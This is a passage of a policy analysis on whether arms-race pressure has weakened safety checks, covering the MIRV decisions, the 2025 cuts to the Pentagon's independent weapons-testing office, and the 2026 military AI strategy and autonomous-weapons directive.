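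The danger from MIRVs depends on their accuracy and on where the missiles are based. American officials did not consider the MIRVs on their Poseidon submarine missiles accurate enough to destroy silos. Submarines also limited what a first strike could achieve. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara counted 656 missiles on 41 American submarines, most of them hidden at sea at any time. Even a perfect Soviet attack on the silos would have left the United States able to retaliate, so the main danger of MIRVs was that they would make both governments more nervous in a crisis.

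### The decision to test and deploy

Johnson authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965. Two years later State Department experts proposed a ban on testing new weapons that would have covered MIRVs, but the Joint Chiefs insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. The first MIRV flight test took place on 16 August 1968. Within a week Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia, which delayed the planned Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) until November 1969. The diplomat Raymond Garthoff believes that, without the invasion, Johnson would have been prepared to propose a complete ban on both MIRVs and ABMs.

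The delay mattered because a ban was much easier to check before the tests were finished. Satellites and radar could observe flight tests, but they could not count the warheads inside a missile in its silo. By June 1969 the United States had flight-tested MIRVs on land-based missiles seven times and scheduled another 21 tests for the following year.

That spring Gerard Smith, ACDA's director, proposed "Stop Where We Are", a plan for both countries to freeze their missile forces, ABMs and MIRV tests. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* from June 1969, the supporting analysis found that 79 per cent of American land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978 under the freeze. Smith put the figure at 44 per cent without any agreement. ACDA predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles. Four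 hundred SS-9s would then carry 3,200 warheads, enough to aim three at every Minuteman silo.

The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* record that Nixon dismissed the plan in June 1969 as a "gimmick" and said that "First strike, counterforce can be an asset". Counterforce means attacking the enemy's weapons instead of its cities. The notes are too terse to show exactly what he meant, but he evidently did not share ACDA's fear of counterforce weapons. A month later Smith warned that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon forbade him to offer the freeze to the Soviet Union.

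In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but not on producing them, and demanded inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment, but not testing, with no inspections. Each proposal favoured the side that made it, because the Americans had nearly finished testing and the Soviets had yet to catch up. Kieninger argues that Kissinger designed the American offer to satisfy Congress and to ensure that Moscow would refuse it. John McCloy, who chaired the outside advisory committee, told Nixon that June that the policy "almost insures a new round of arms competition". The Senate had also called for a suspension in a non-binding resolution, passed by 72 votes to 6.

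The United States had finished testing MIRVs by that summer and deployed them while the talks went on. The 1972 Interim Agreement, signed alongside the ABM Treaty, limited missile launchers but not warheads. It let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based missiles to America's 1,054, which the White House defended by pointing to the American lead in warheads, roughly 5,900 to 3,700. But the Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973, deployed them from 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. According to a U.S. Department of Defense history, a couple of hundred of the new missiles could have destroyed America's Minuteman missiles in a surprise attack.

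In March 1973 Kissinger complained privately that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would make it "a first strike world again". In December 1974 he told reporters that he regretted not considering "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully when the decision was made. Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) calls this less than candid, because everyone involved knew what the consequences would be. The records support this. Kissinger had chaired the meeting at which Smith presented the survival figures, and two of his own staff had come to support the freeze.

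### The case for MIRVs

General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the decision in August 1969. He argued that American missiles needed MIRVs to get through Soviet defences and to cover a growing list of targets. His *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)* (1969) also points out that the Soviets had abandoned an earlier pause in nuclear testing without warning, and that they might find ways to test MIRVs unseen. McNamara had also accepted the argument about Soviet defences. Kieninger describes him as an opponent of the programme, but McNamara's memo of December 1966 lists Minuteman missiles with three MIRVs among the measures for overcoming those defences.

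This was a reasonable precaution while nobody knew how far those defences would spread. It became a poor one in May 1972, when the treaty limited the Soviet Union to 200 interceptors. American submarines alone carried more than three times that many missiles.

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, had a better argument for MIRVs. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year during the talks, Congress was hostile to military spending, and MIRVs were a cheap way to ensure that more American warheads survived an attack. Cameron adds that a technological lead helped to reassure allies such as West Germany, which might otherwise have wanted their own nuclear weapons. If Moscow had accepted Smith's freeze, it would have answered Laird by stopping the Soviet build-up too, but nobody found out whether Moscow would accept it.

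### Why the outcomes differed

Cost and performance were probably the main reasons the United States agreed to limit ABMs but not MIRVs. A national ABM system needed tens of billions of dollars and new sites, so Congress had to vote on it in public every year, and opponents kept finding new arguments in the tests and studies. MIRVs worked, and they went on missiles the country already had. The United States was also ahead in MIRVs, so Nixon and Kissinger saw a ban as giving up an advantage. With ABMs, they could trade away a system that Congress was unlikely to fund in full anyway.

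Verification problems explain less of the failure to ban MIRVs than officials claimed. Satellites could detect large ABM radars, which take years to build, but the CIA representative at the June 1969 meeting also thought a comprehensive freeze would be the easiest agreement to check. McCloy's committee believed that the United States could monitor a MIRV ban without inspections. The main difficulty was timing, because each successful test made a later ban harder to verify and less attractive to the side that was behind. A pause in US testing in 1969 would have kept a ban possible with little disadvantage to the United States, since the Soviet Union did not begin its own MIRV tests for another four years.

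Soviet preferences mattered too. Moscow pressed for limits on ABMs, but its negotiators never raised MIRVs in the first round of talks, and Nixon had forbidden Smith to ask about them. William Hyland, a close colleague of Kissinger's, later called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the talks. But he doubted that Nixon could have made the Pentagon accept limits on both weapons and then persuaded the Soviets to agree.

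ACDA had staff, access to intelligence and a seat at the meetings in both cases, so the lack of an office to object cannot explain the difference. But it could not delay a test, and the White House could bypass it. In January 1971, two days after Smith suggested seeking a complete ban on ABMs, Kissinger privately offered the Soviet ambassador a deal that would let both countries keep some. The MIRV decision therefore counts as crowding out only in the sense that ACDA lost authority. Nixon overrode the agency's advice largely to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, but also because he was interested in counterforce and wanted to use the talks as leverage over Vietnam.

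## The cuts to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, 2025–2026

In May 2025 the Pentagon removed most of the staff of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees operational testing and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. Its job, like ACDA's, is to raise objections, but ACDA kept its staff and its place in meetings even as it lost the argument over MIRVs. If a race over military AI is displacing testing in the United States, the effect ought to be visible at DOT&E.

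### Why Congress wanted an independent tester

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after the Senate voted 91 to 5 in favor. According to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the American watchdog group POGO, two weapons did much to persuade Congress: the M16 rifle, which had jammed in combat with deadly results, and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which had become an embarrassment.

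A new weapon goes through three kinds of test. Developmental tests check whether a prototype meets its specification, and the manufacturer may run them. Operational tests use weapons from the production line, and the law bars the manufacturer from taking part. Live-fire tests show what a weapon does to a target, or what enemy fire does to a vehicle and its crew. Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties in 1986, after Air Force colonel James Burton had struggled for years to get the Army to fire anti-tank weapons at a Bradley armoured vehicle loaded with fuel and ammunition.

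The armed services have their own test teams. DOT&E approves their test plans, checks that the teams followed them and judges the results. In many cases a service may not buy more than about 10 per cent of the weapons it wants until the office has reported to Congress. But the office cannot make its superiors fix the faults it reports, and the defence secretary can go ahead despite a bad report, as happened with the F-35 fighter.

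In the budget year that ended in September 2025, the office judged 4 of 11 systems fully effective and 3 of 13 suitable, which mostly means reliable, safe and available when needed. Over the previous nine years, about half had met each standard, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). These weapons had already satisfied their developers, so a military service that skipped operational testing would often have fielded a weapon with a serious problem without knowing it.

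The V-22 Osprey crash of April 2000 shows the harm that skipping tests can do, although the programme skipped them because of schedule pressure, not an arms race. DOT&E had existed for 17 years by then, so having an independent testing office does not guarantee that a programme will do the tests it planned.

### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, with at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best weapons quickly. He gave officials seven days to issue dismissal notices and end all contractor support, and estimated that the changes would save more than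 $300 million a year. Most of that had to come from contractors and test programmes, since 100 civil servants would cost only $25 million a year even at $250,000 each.

Published accounts differ on how many people worked at the office before the order. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 126 authorised civilian posts. Only 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defence official told Military Times that the office had 94 people, 82 civilian and 12 military. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported 118 civilians.

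Vacant posts explain part of the difference. The official may also have left out civilians on loan from the armed services, whom the memo sent back to their own departments. Going from 126 civilian posts to 30 is a cut of 76 per cent, while going from 94 people to 45, including military staff, is a cut of 52 per cent. The order allowed for slightly more military staff than the office had.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published that June, breaks the authorised civilian posts down by area.

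| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89, not 126. The missing 37 posts may have belonged to a directorate that has no row in the table because the reorganisation abolished it. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), that directorate handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. If so, the table leaves out one of the teams most likely to have dealt with AI.

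The office had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025, although it issued six rounds of dismissal notices between June and October. By January 2026, it had rebuilt its cyber team almost completely and its space team to nearly two-thirds of its former size, but land warfare still had only about a quarter of its former posts.

### What the auditors found

The staff who assess individual weapons, called action officers, told the auditors that they each now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. Electronic warfare was a particular gap. GAO also found that the office had lost access to test data for about two months, because the cancelled contract was with the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit research centre that stores the data. Officers taking over from dismissed colleagues could not look up earlier results. The office had also lost some of the secure rooms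 it needs for work on classified weapons.

The deputy directors had been senior executives, with a standing roughly equal to a two-star general's when they dealt with the people buying the weapons. The reorganisation gave their duties to action officers who supervise nobody. The auditors reported that the old arrangement had helped the services to take the office seriously. The office lost authority in a way that a budget would not show, because a general can more easily dismiss a junior official who asks for another month of trials.

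The audit also found that the changes streamlined some processes, and the office gained a technical director. It identifies a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but doesn't identify any weapon that has done so. Much of the evidence about that risk comes from the action officers, who have an interest in getting their colleagues back. But they are also best placed to know whether they can do the work, and the staffing figures support their account.

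The number of programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 from 2021 to 2024. Several of the reasons for the drop were innocent. Some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that some no longer needed its oversight. DOT&E says the change came from a review against its usual criteria of cost, interest from Congress or the Pentagon, and importance in combat.

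The timing makes it hard to believe that the testing office was only tidying up its list. On 5 August 2025 the Pentagon sent Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, a list of 251 programmes. Two days later the testing office posted a new list, dated 31 July, that left out 94 of them, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). The testing office had just lost most of its staff, which gave it an obvious reason to decide that it needed to watch fewer weapons. By the end of September the total was back up to 173.

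Even after these removals, each person had more to do. The office had about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the order and nearly four in January 2026. If the 89 posts in GAO's table are used as the starting point instead, the ratio rose from three to nearly four. The ratio is a crude measure of workload, because a submarine takes more work than a radio and some of the posts are administrative.

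The total of 173 also overstates how many operational tests the office oversees, because it includes weapons the office now follows only for live-fire testing. POGO counted 152 programmes marked for operational testing in August, down from 251 in May. The Army's new rifle, the XM7, was one of those that lost this oversight. The office had found that the rifle, with its computerised sight, was unlikely to get through a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. The Army can still test the rifle, but it no longer has to satisfy anyone outside the Army that the tests are good enough.

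Fast-track programmes may be a bigger gap in oversight than the shorter list. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets the services develop and field weapons quickly by skipping some of the usual steps. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but in February 2026 only 15 of about 110 were on its list. Action officers feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, though GAO did not report that any service had done so. The law does not explicitly require DOT&E to oversee these programmes, and GAO asked Congress to consider whether it should.

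The annual report contains an early sign of lower output. It lists 28 evaluations of individual systems for the budget year, of which at least 23 date from the eight months up to May 2025 and at most five from the four months after the order. Four months are too few to be sure of a trend, because the timing of reports depends on when the trials happen. Since most of the evaluations predate the order, the office's reassuring finding that testing was about as adequate as in the previous nine years mostly describes the period before the cut.

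### Why AI systems need more testing

Older weapons are also hard to test, but they stay the same afterward. An artillery shell that passes its trials in March will behave in much the same way in October. But developers may retrain a target-recognition program several times over the same months, and each new version can lose abilities the last one had. The earlier trials are then only indirect evidence about the software troops are using.

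A second difficulty is predicting how a program will perform in unfamiliar conditions. Engineers can often use physics and a few test firings to predict how a shell will fly in cold air. But a program trained on pictures of tanks in a desert may fail on tanks in snow, and engineers have no formula to predict how much worse it will perform. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one tank in 100, testers need about 300 trials in a row without a miss. Testing to that standard in every combination of five kinds of terrain and four kinds of weather, by day and by night, would take about 12,000 trials.

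Testers can reduce that number by choosing trials cleverly and using simulations, but somebody then has to check the simulations against reality. DOT&E rejected only two test plans and strategies in the 2025 budget year, both because the programme lacked the resources for such checks.

Enemies make the problem worse because they look for the failures. Suppose the program detects 99 tanks in 100 in random trials, and the ones it misses are always hidden by an unusual pattern of camouflage netting. An enemy who discovers the pattern can put the netting on every tank, and the program may then miss nearly all of them. Enemies adapt to older weapons too, for example by jamming a missile's guidance, but engineers usually understand how the guidance works and can guess where it is weak. With a learned program, the enemy may find the weakness before the program's designers do.

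The Pentagon knew about these problems before it cut the office. RAND had warned in 2019 that the Pentagon's methods for testing AI were far from adequate, and the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) examined the subject for the Air Force. DOT&E wrote in its latest report that the Pentagon needs better ranges for testing groups of uncrewed vehicles together, and more testers who understand AI. Much of this work is developing test methods that do not exist yet, and it is easy to class as non-statutory because no law requires those tests.

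### Which AI programmes lost oversight

It is hard to show that the cuts hit AI programmes in particular. The September 2025 list still includes the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters), the Army's TITAN (a ground station that turns sensor data into targets), and several uncrewed boats and submarines. None of the removed programmes that POGO and Warren's office named is mainly an AI system.

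Some of the removed programmes do matter for stability, though. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, they included the Upgraded Early Warning Radar and several satellite programmes for detecting missile launches. A false alarm from one of these could have far worse consequences than a jammed rifle. But at least one removal, that of a satellite ground system, has an innocent explanation, because DOT&E had published its evaluation of the system that March. Other missile-warning satellites remain on the list.

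The effect on AI is therefore mostly indirect. The systems still under oversight share fewer testers, and the directorate for emerging technologies no longer exists. New drones and software are also more likely than warships to be acquired through a fast route that the office barely covers. The September list has no entry for Replicator, the drone programme that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) took over later that year. The reorganisation did not necessarily remove it, and the office may follow some of the drones under other names.

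Some of the office's AI work has continued. In 2025 it worked with the military command that defends North America on how staff should use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarise documents accurately. This is useful, but much easier than finding out how a drone chooses targets in battle.

### The budget and the missing reports

Congress did not accept the savings and gave the office $336 million for 2026, almost as much as the year before. It also told the defence secretary, in that year's defence authorisation act, to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. The Pentagon then asked to cut the office's funding by two-thirds for 2027. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), published by the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name.

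| Budget line | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live-fire testing | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Test activities and analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | 0 |
| Total | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |

A few of these reductions may be transfers, since a new $9 million line for live-fire testing appears elsewhere in the request. The Pentagon also wants to increase a central fund for testing equipment from $808 million to $1,154 million. It would therefore pay for better test facilities while spending much less on the people who independently judge whether the services have used them properly.

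A shortage of money cannot explain the cut to DOT&E. The same request would raise total spending on research, development and testing from $210 billion to $344 billion, with a huge increase for autonomous weapons. The $224 million cut from DOT&E is less than 0.2 per cent of the overall $134 billion increase.

Outsiders can also see less of what the office does. Robert Behler, who led it during the first Trump administration, had doubted that 30 people could manage its work, especially the annual report, which ran to 498 pages for 2024. The office published the next report in March 2026, about two months later in the year than the previous one. But by 31 July all the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to a second letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). That month, the page for DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026) also showed that the list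 of programmes was available only to people with a military identity card.

Warren and the other signatories argued that the law requires unclassified reports. The passage they quoted requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version, but not to keep it on a website. Removing the reports from the website makes it harder for anyone outside the government to find out whether the cuts are doing harm. The Pentagon was also required to give Congress a report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, but had still not done so that May.

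### Speed, savings or rivalry

The Pentagon defends the cut by arguing that the services already test their weapons, so a second layer of officials adds delay. Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accepted that a smaller office could speed up fielding. The argument has some merit, because every review takes time and soldiers can die waiting for a useful weapon as well as from using a bad one.

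But the second layer exists because the first has a conflict of interest. A service that has promised Congress a new aircraft does not want its own testers to find that the aircraft is unreliable. The military's nuclear safety groups had a similar conflict, because they reported to the service that wanted the weapon. The Pentagon also has not shown that DOT&E was slowing it down. In fiscal year 2025, the office approved 115 test plans and strategies and rejected two, which suggests that it was not obstructive, though the figures don't show how long the approvals took. Lawmakers repeatedly asked for the analysis behind the cuts and had not received it by August 2026.

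In December 2025 GAO proposed a different remedy for slow testing. It recommended 13 changes to the Pentagon's testing policies, such as involving testers from the start of a programme and testing in short, repeated rounds. GAO reported that the Pentagon agreed fully with seven, partly with five and not at all with one. The changes would catch faults while they are still cheap to fix but would take more of the testers' time, at least early on. Shelby Oakley, who directed the work, said the problems had lasted through many administrations over 35 years, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Hegseth was right that the system needed reform, but that is a weak reason to remove the people who could help carry it out.

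Speed was clearly one of his motives. DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, reported that he said in a video that the reorganisation would help troops to "get what they need faster". In November 2025 he said at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." By acquisition risk he presumably meant the chance that a programme wastes money or disappoints. The trade-off makes sense when a weapon's faults show up harmlessly in the factory, but if nobody finds them until the weapon is in combat, soldiers bear the acquisition risk too.

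The order was also part of wider cuts. The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, according to beSpacific's *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce*, which quotes a Military Times article. The Pentagon has acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the review that led to the DOT&E cuts. An average cut of a tenth does not explain why DOT&E lost three-quarters of its civilian posts, but another office also lost most of its staff. That August the Pentagon reduced its technical library from 193 staff to 40, and its spokesman cited "duplicative functions" and a "core statutory mission", as Nextgov's *Defense tech office cuts staff down to 40* (2025) reported. A race with China is unlikely to have been the reason for cutting the library. The Pentagon's AI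 office closed its technology directorate around the same time, also for the sake of efficiency, so the cuts affected people working on AI too.

Warren and Representative Donald Norcross raised the possibility, citing press reports, that the cut was retaliation for the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. The Pentagon replied that DOT&E would work out the right level of oversight for the programme, according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025). The evidence for retaliation is thin, and Golden Dome was still on the office's oversight list in September 2025, so any attempt to shield it from scrutiny had not yet worked.

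The case easily meets the first condition for crowding out, since the office lost staff, expertise, rank and programmes. On the present evidence, it does not meet the second. Hegseth named no rival in his memo, and efficiency drives were also cutting offices unrelated to fielding weapons. A wish for speed can come from impatience with bureaucracy, which new defence secretaries often feel, as well as from fear of China. Fear of a rival might even have protected the office, because a government that expected a war soon would especially want to know which of its weapons work.

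The most likely connection between the arms race and the cut is that the race made the cut easier to defend. An official who closes a testing office to save money has to explain what happens if a weapon fails. If he can argue that delay is more dangerous than a failed weapon, supporters of testing have to justify the delay. Hegseth adopted "speed to delivery" as his organising principle six months after the memo, so that principle alone cannot show why he signed the order, but it makes the Pentagon less likely to restore the posts voluntarily.

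## The American military AI strategy of 2026 and its rules on delay

Hegseth named no rival when he shrank DOT&E, but competition is the main reason for haste in his AI strategy. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) sent its senior leaders a six-page memo. In it, Hegseth calls military AI a race, at one point an "AI arms race", and orders changes to who may delay a system and for how long.

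### What the memo changes

The memo sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each of which has six months to give a first demonstration. One, GenAI.mil, gives commercial chatbots to three million staff. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

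Project leaders report every month to the deputy secretary and to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. The reports focus on how fast each project deploys and improves its software. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's work on AI, also ranks a longer list of projects by "speed and impact". Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and what it contributes to missions.

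Hegseth did not ask for matching figures on errors, failed trials or near misses. "Mission impact" would presumably reflect a failure that spoiled an operation, but it would not show that a program confuses buses with missile launchers in a country where nobody has used it yet. A project leader who has to show progress every month has a reason to put off the trial most likely to go badly.

The memo also requires the CDAO to make the newest commercial models deployable within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Commanders do not have to use every new model, and testers can run thousands of automated checks on a chatbot in a day, but operational tests take longer. Completing the 12,000 trials in the earlier target-recognition example within 30 days would require 400 trials a day, and the testers would have to start again when the next version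 came out.

Hegseth told officials to "eliminate blockers" to data sharing, approval to run software on military networks, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The sentence is ambiguous, but it seems more likely that he meant the rules on testing are themselves blockers, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding" and he goes on to ask officials to approach risk as if the country were at war. Read literally, the sentence asks officials to remove whatever gets in the way of testing, such as a shortage of test ranges, which would be good for safety.

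Michael set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth did not specify who sits on the board, whether testers have to agree to a waiver or whether the board must record its reasons. Michael also receives the speed reports and oversees the CDAO. According to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved it under the research and engineering office. The CDAO contains the division responsible for making military AI trustworthy, so Michael is now in charge of speed, safety staff and waivers.

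Andrew Mapes, a CDAO official, disagrees that the move weakened the office. He argues in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it made AI more prominent and freed the staff from some administrative work. These changes could plausibly help the office deliver software, but they don't help a safety specialist who wants to raise an objection with someone above Michael.

Two smaller rules put the burden of proof on people who might cause delays. An office that refuses the CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. The Pentagon's director of cost assessment will review the funding of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. A commander could comply by including an AI system and switching it off halfway through, which would usefully test how troops cope without it. But an exercise in fighting without AI from the start,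 or in talking to an adversary during a crisis, might lose funding.

The memo's general judgement is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what its designers and users intend. If Hegseth meant this, he is accepting that some systems will do things nobody wanted. In a bureaucracy, the word can also mean agreement between offices, in which case he is accepting that some projects will go ahead before every office has agreed. He may have meant either, and both weaken the position of an official who asks for more time.

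### Which earlier checks survive

The Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* presents the previous administration's 2023 strategy as a way to accelerate the use of AI. According to GAO, that strategy also supported "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO says it also let each part of the department proceed according to its own maturity and missions. The department had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and, in 2022, a plan with 64 tasks for applying them.

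Hegseth's memo keeps the phrase "Responsible AI" but redefines it to cover models that answer objectively, without "ideological tuning", and that come without usage policies restricting lawful military applications. He did not repeal the ethical principles or the 2022 plan, but he told the CDAO to align all existing AI guidance with the memo.

Too few people are available to carry out the plan. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the CDAO had filled only 3 of its 10 Responsible AI posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete that April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, which is itself partly safety work. The gap in meetings began before Hegseth took office and ended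 before he signed the strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused it.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's summary of the same audit, reports that the CDAO is unlikely to fill the vacancies while it restructures. The Pentagon nevertheless accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. GAO also asked ten military organisations about one AI system each. Four knew of no requirements that matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Pentagon has 378 reported uses of AI, so these ten selected cases do not show how common such gaps are.

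A framework issued with President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, set firmer rules. It prohibited agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions by the president to start or stop using nuclear weapons. For "high-impact" uses of AI, it required agencies to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and monitor it afterwards. Agencies could waive some of these practices if following them would seriously impede critical operations. Donald Trump cancelled NSM-25 and its associated guidance in June 2026.

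| Check | Origin | Position after June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, testing and monitoring of high-impact AI | Framework issued with NSM-25 | Cancelled, with a new policy due within 90 days |
| Ethical principles and Responsible AI plan | Pentagon policy, 2020 and 2022 | Still exist, but the CDAO must bring them into line with the January memo |
| Human judgement and senior review for autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Still required, but the president has ordered an update |
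| Operational and live-fire testing of major weapons | Statute | The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive it |

The statutes cover conventional weapons better than software. A warship programme has to wait for DOT&E's report before full production, but that rule may not apply to fast-track programmes, and a chatbot that helps to plan attacks may not count as a weapon. Congress has started to address this. Both armed services committees' versions of the 2026 defence authorisation act included AI governance frameworks and teams to assess and oversee models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

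### Directive 3000.09 and the order to update it

The most important American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as those that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but lays out requirements.

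The central requirement of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander might do this by choosing where and when to release a drone that then finds its own target, so a person need not approve each shot. Developers must also show through realistic testing that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, stays within set limits of time and area, and stops or asks for instructions if it cannot.

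Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden missile attacks. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, testers must check again that its safety features work. That rule would be hard to follow with monthly updates unless retesting became much faster.

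Because the directive is Pentagon policy rather than statute, the Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive parts of it. But under the directive, only the deputy secretary, who outranks Michael, can waive the senior review, and only in cases of urgent military need. Hegseth did not say which rule prevails. A project leader in a hurry might therefore go to the board, although it would be safer to ask the deputy secretary.

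On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered a revision of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year. It also told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". According to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026), the White House had complained that NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption".

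NSPM-11 is nevertheless more careful than the January memo. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. It calls for "rigorous" testing, directs agencies to prioritise research on these qualities, and gives intelligence and defence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. It also provides for an AI test range if Congress funds it. The policy meant to replace NSM-25's framework should follow the government's civilian AI rules where appropriate, so some of the cancelled checks could return.

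Reactions to NSPM-11 differ mainly over whether agencies will take these promises seriously. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying lip service to rights. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, denies that NSPM-11 is deregulation. The memorandum's text is closer to Nguyen's reading than to EPIC's headline, but much depends on the policies that agencies write to carry it out.

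Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, thought 90 days was too short to study what the changes might do. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) pointed out that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing American or allied troops or local civilians. The host country might then withdraw permission for American forces to use its bases. In that case, the United States would lose some of the military reach it was trying to gain through haste. The directive's testing rules address this kind of manipulation.

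An update would not necessarily weaken the directive, since a clearer definition could close a loophole as easily as open one. Even the directive's defenders want some changes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

The update was due on 3 September 2026. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published it, though it may have circulated a draft internally. The 2024 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so lawmakers should learn of a new version even if the public does not. For now, the delay has left the older safeguards in place.

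### Whether a supplier can act as a check

A company that sells AI to the armed forces might also slow a risky use by refusing to allow it. Hegseth's memo removes this option by requiring officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. The phrase leaves the Pentagon broad freedom, because Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

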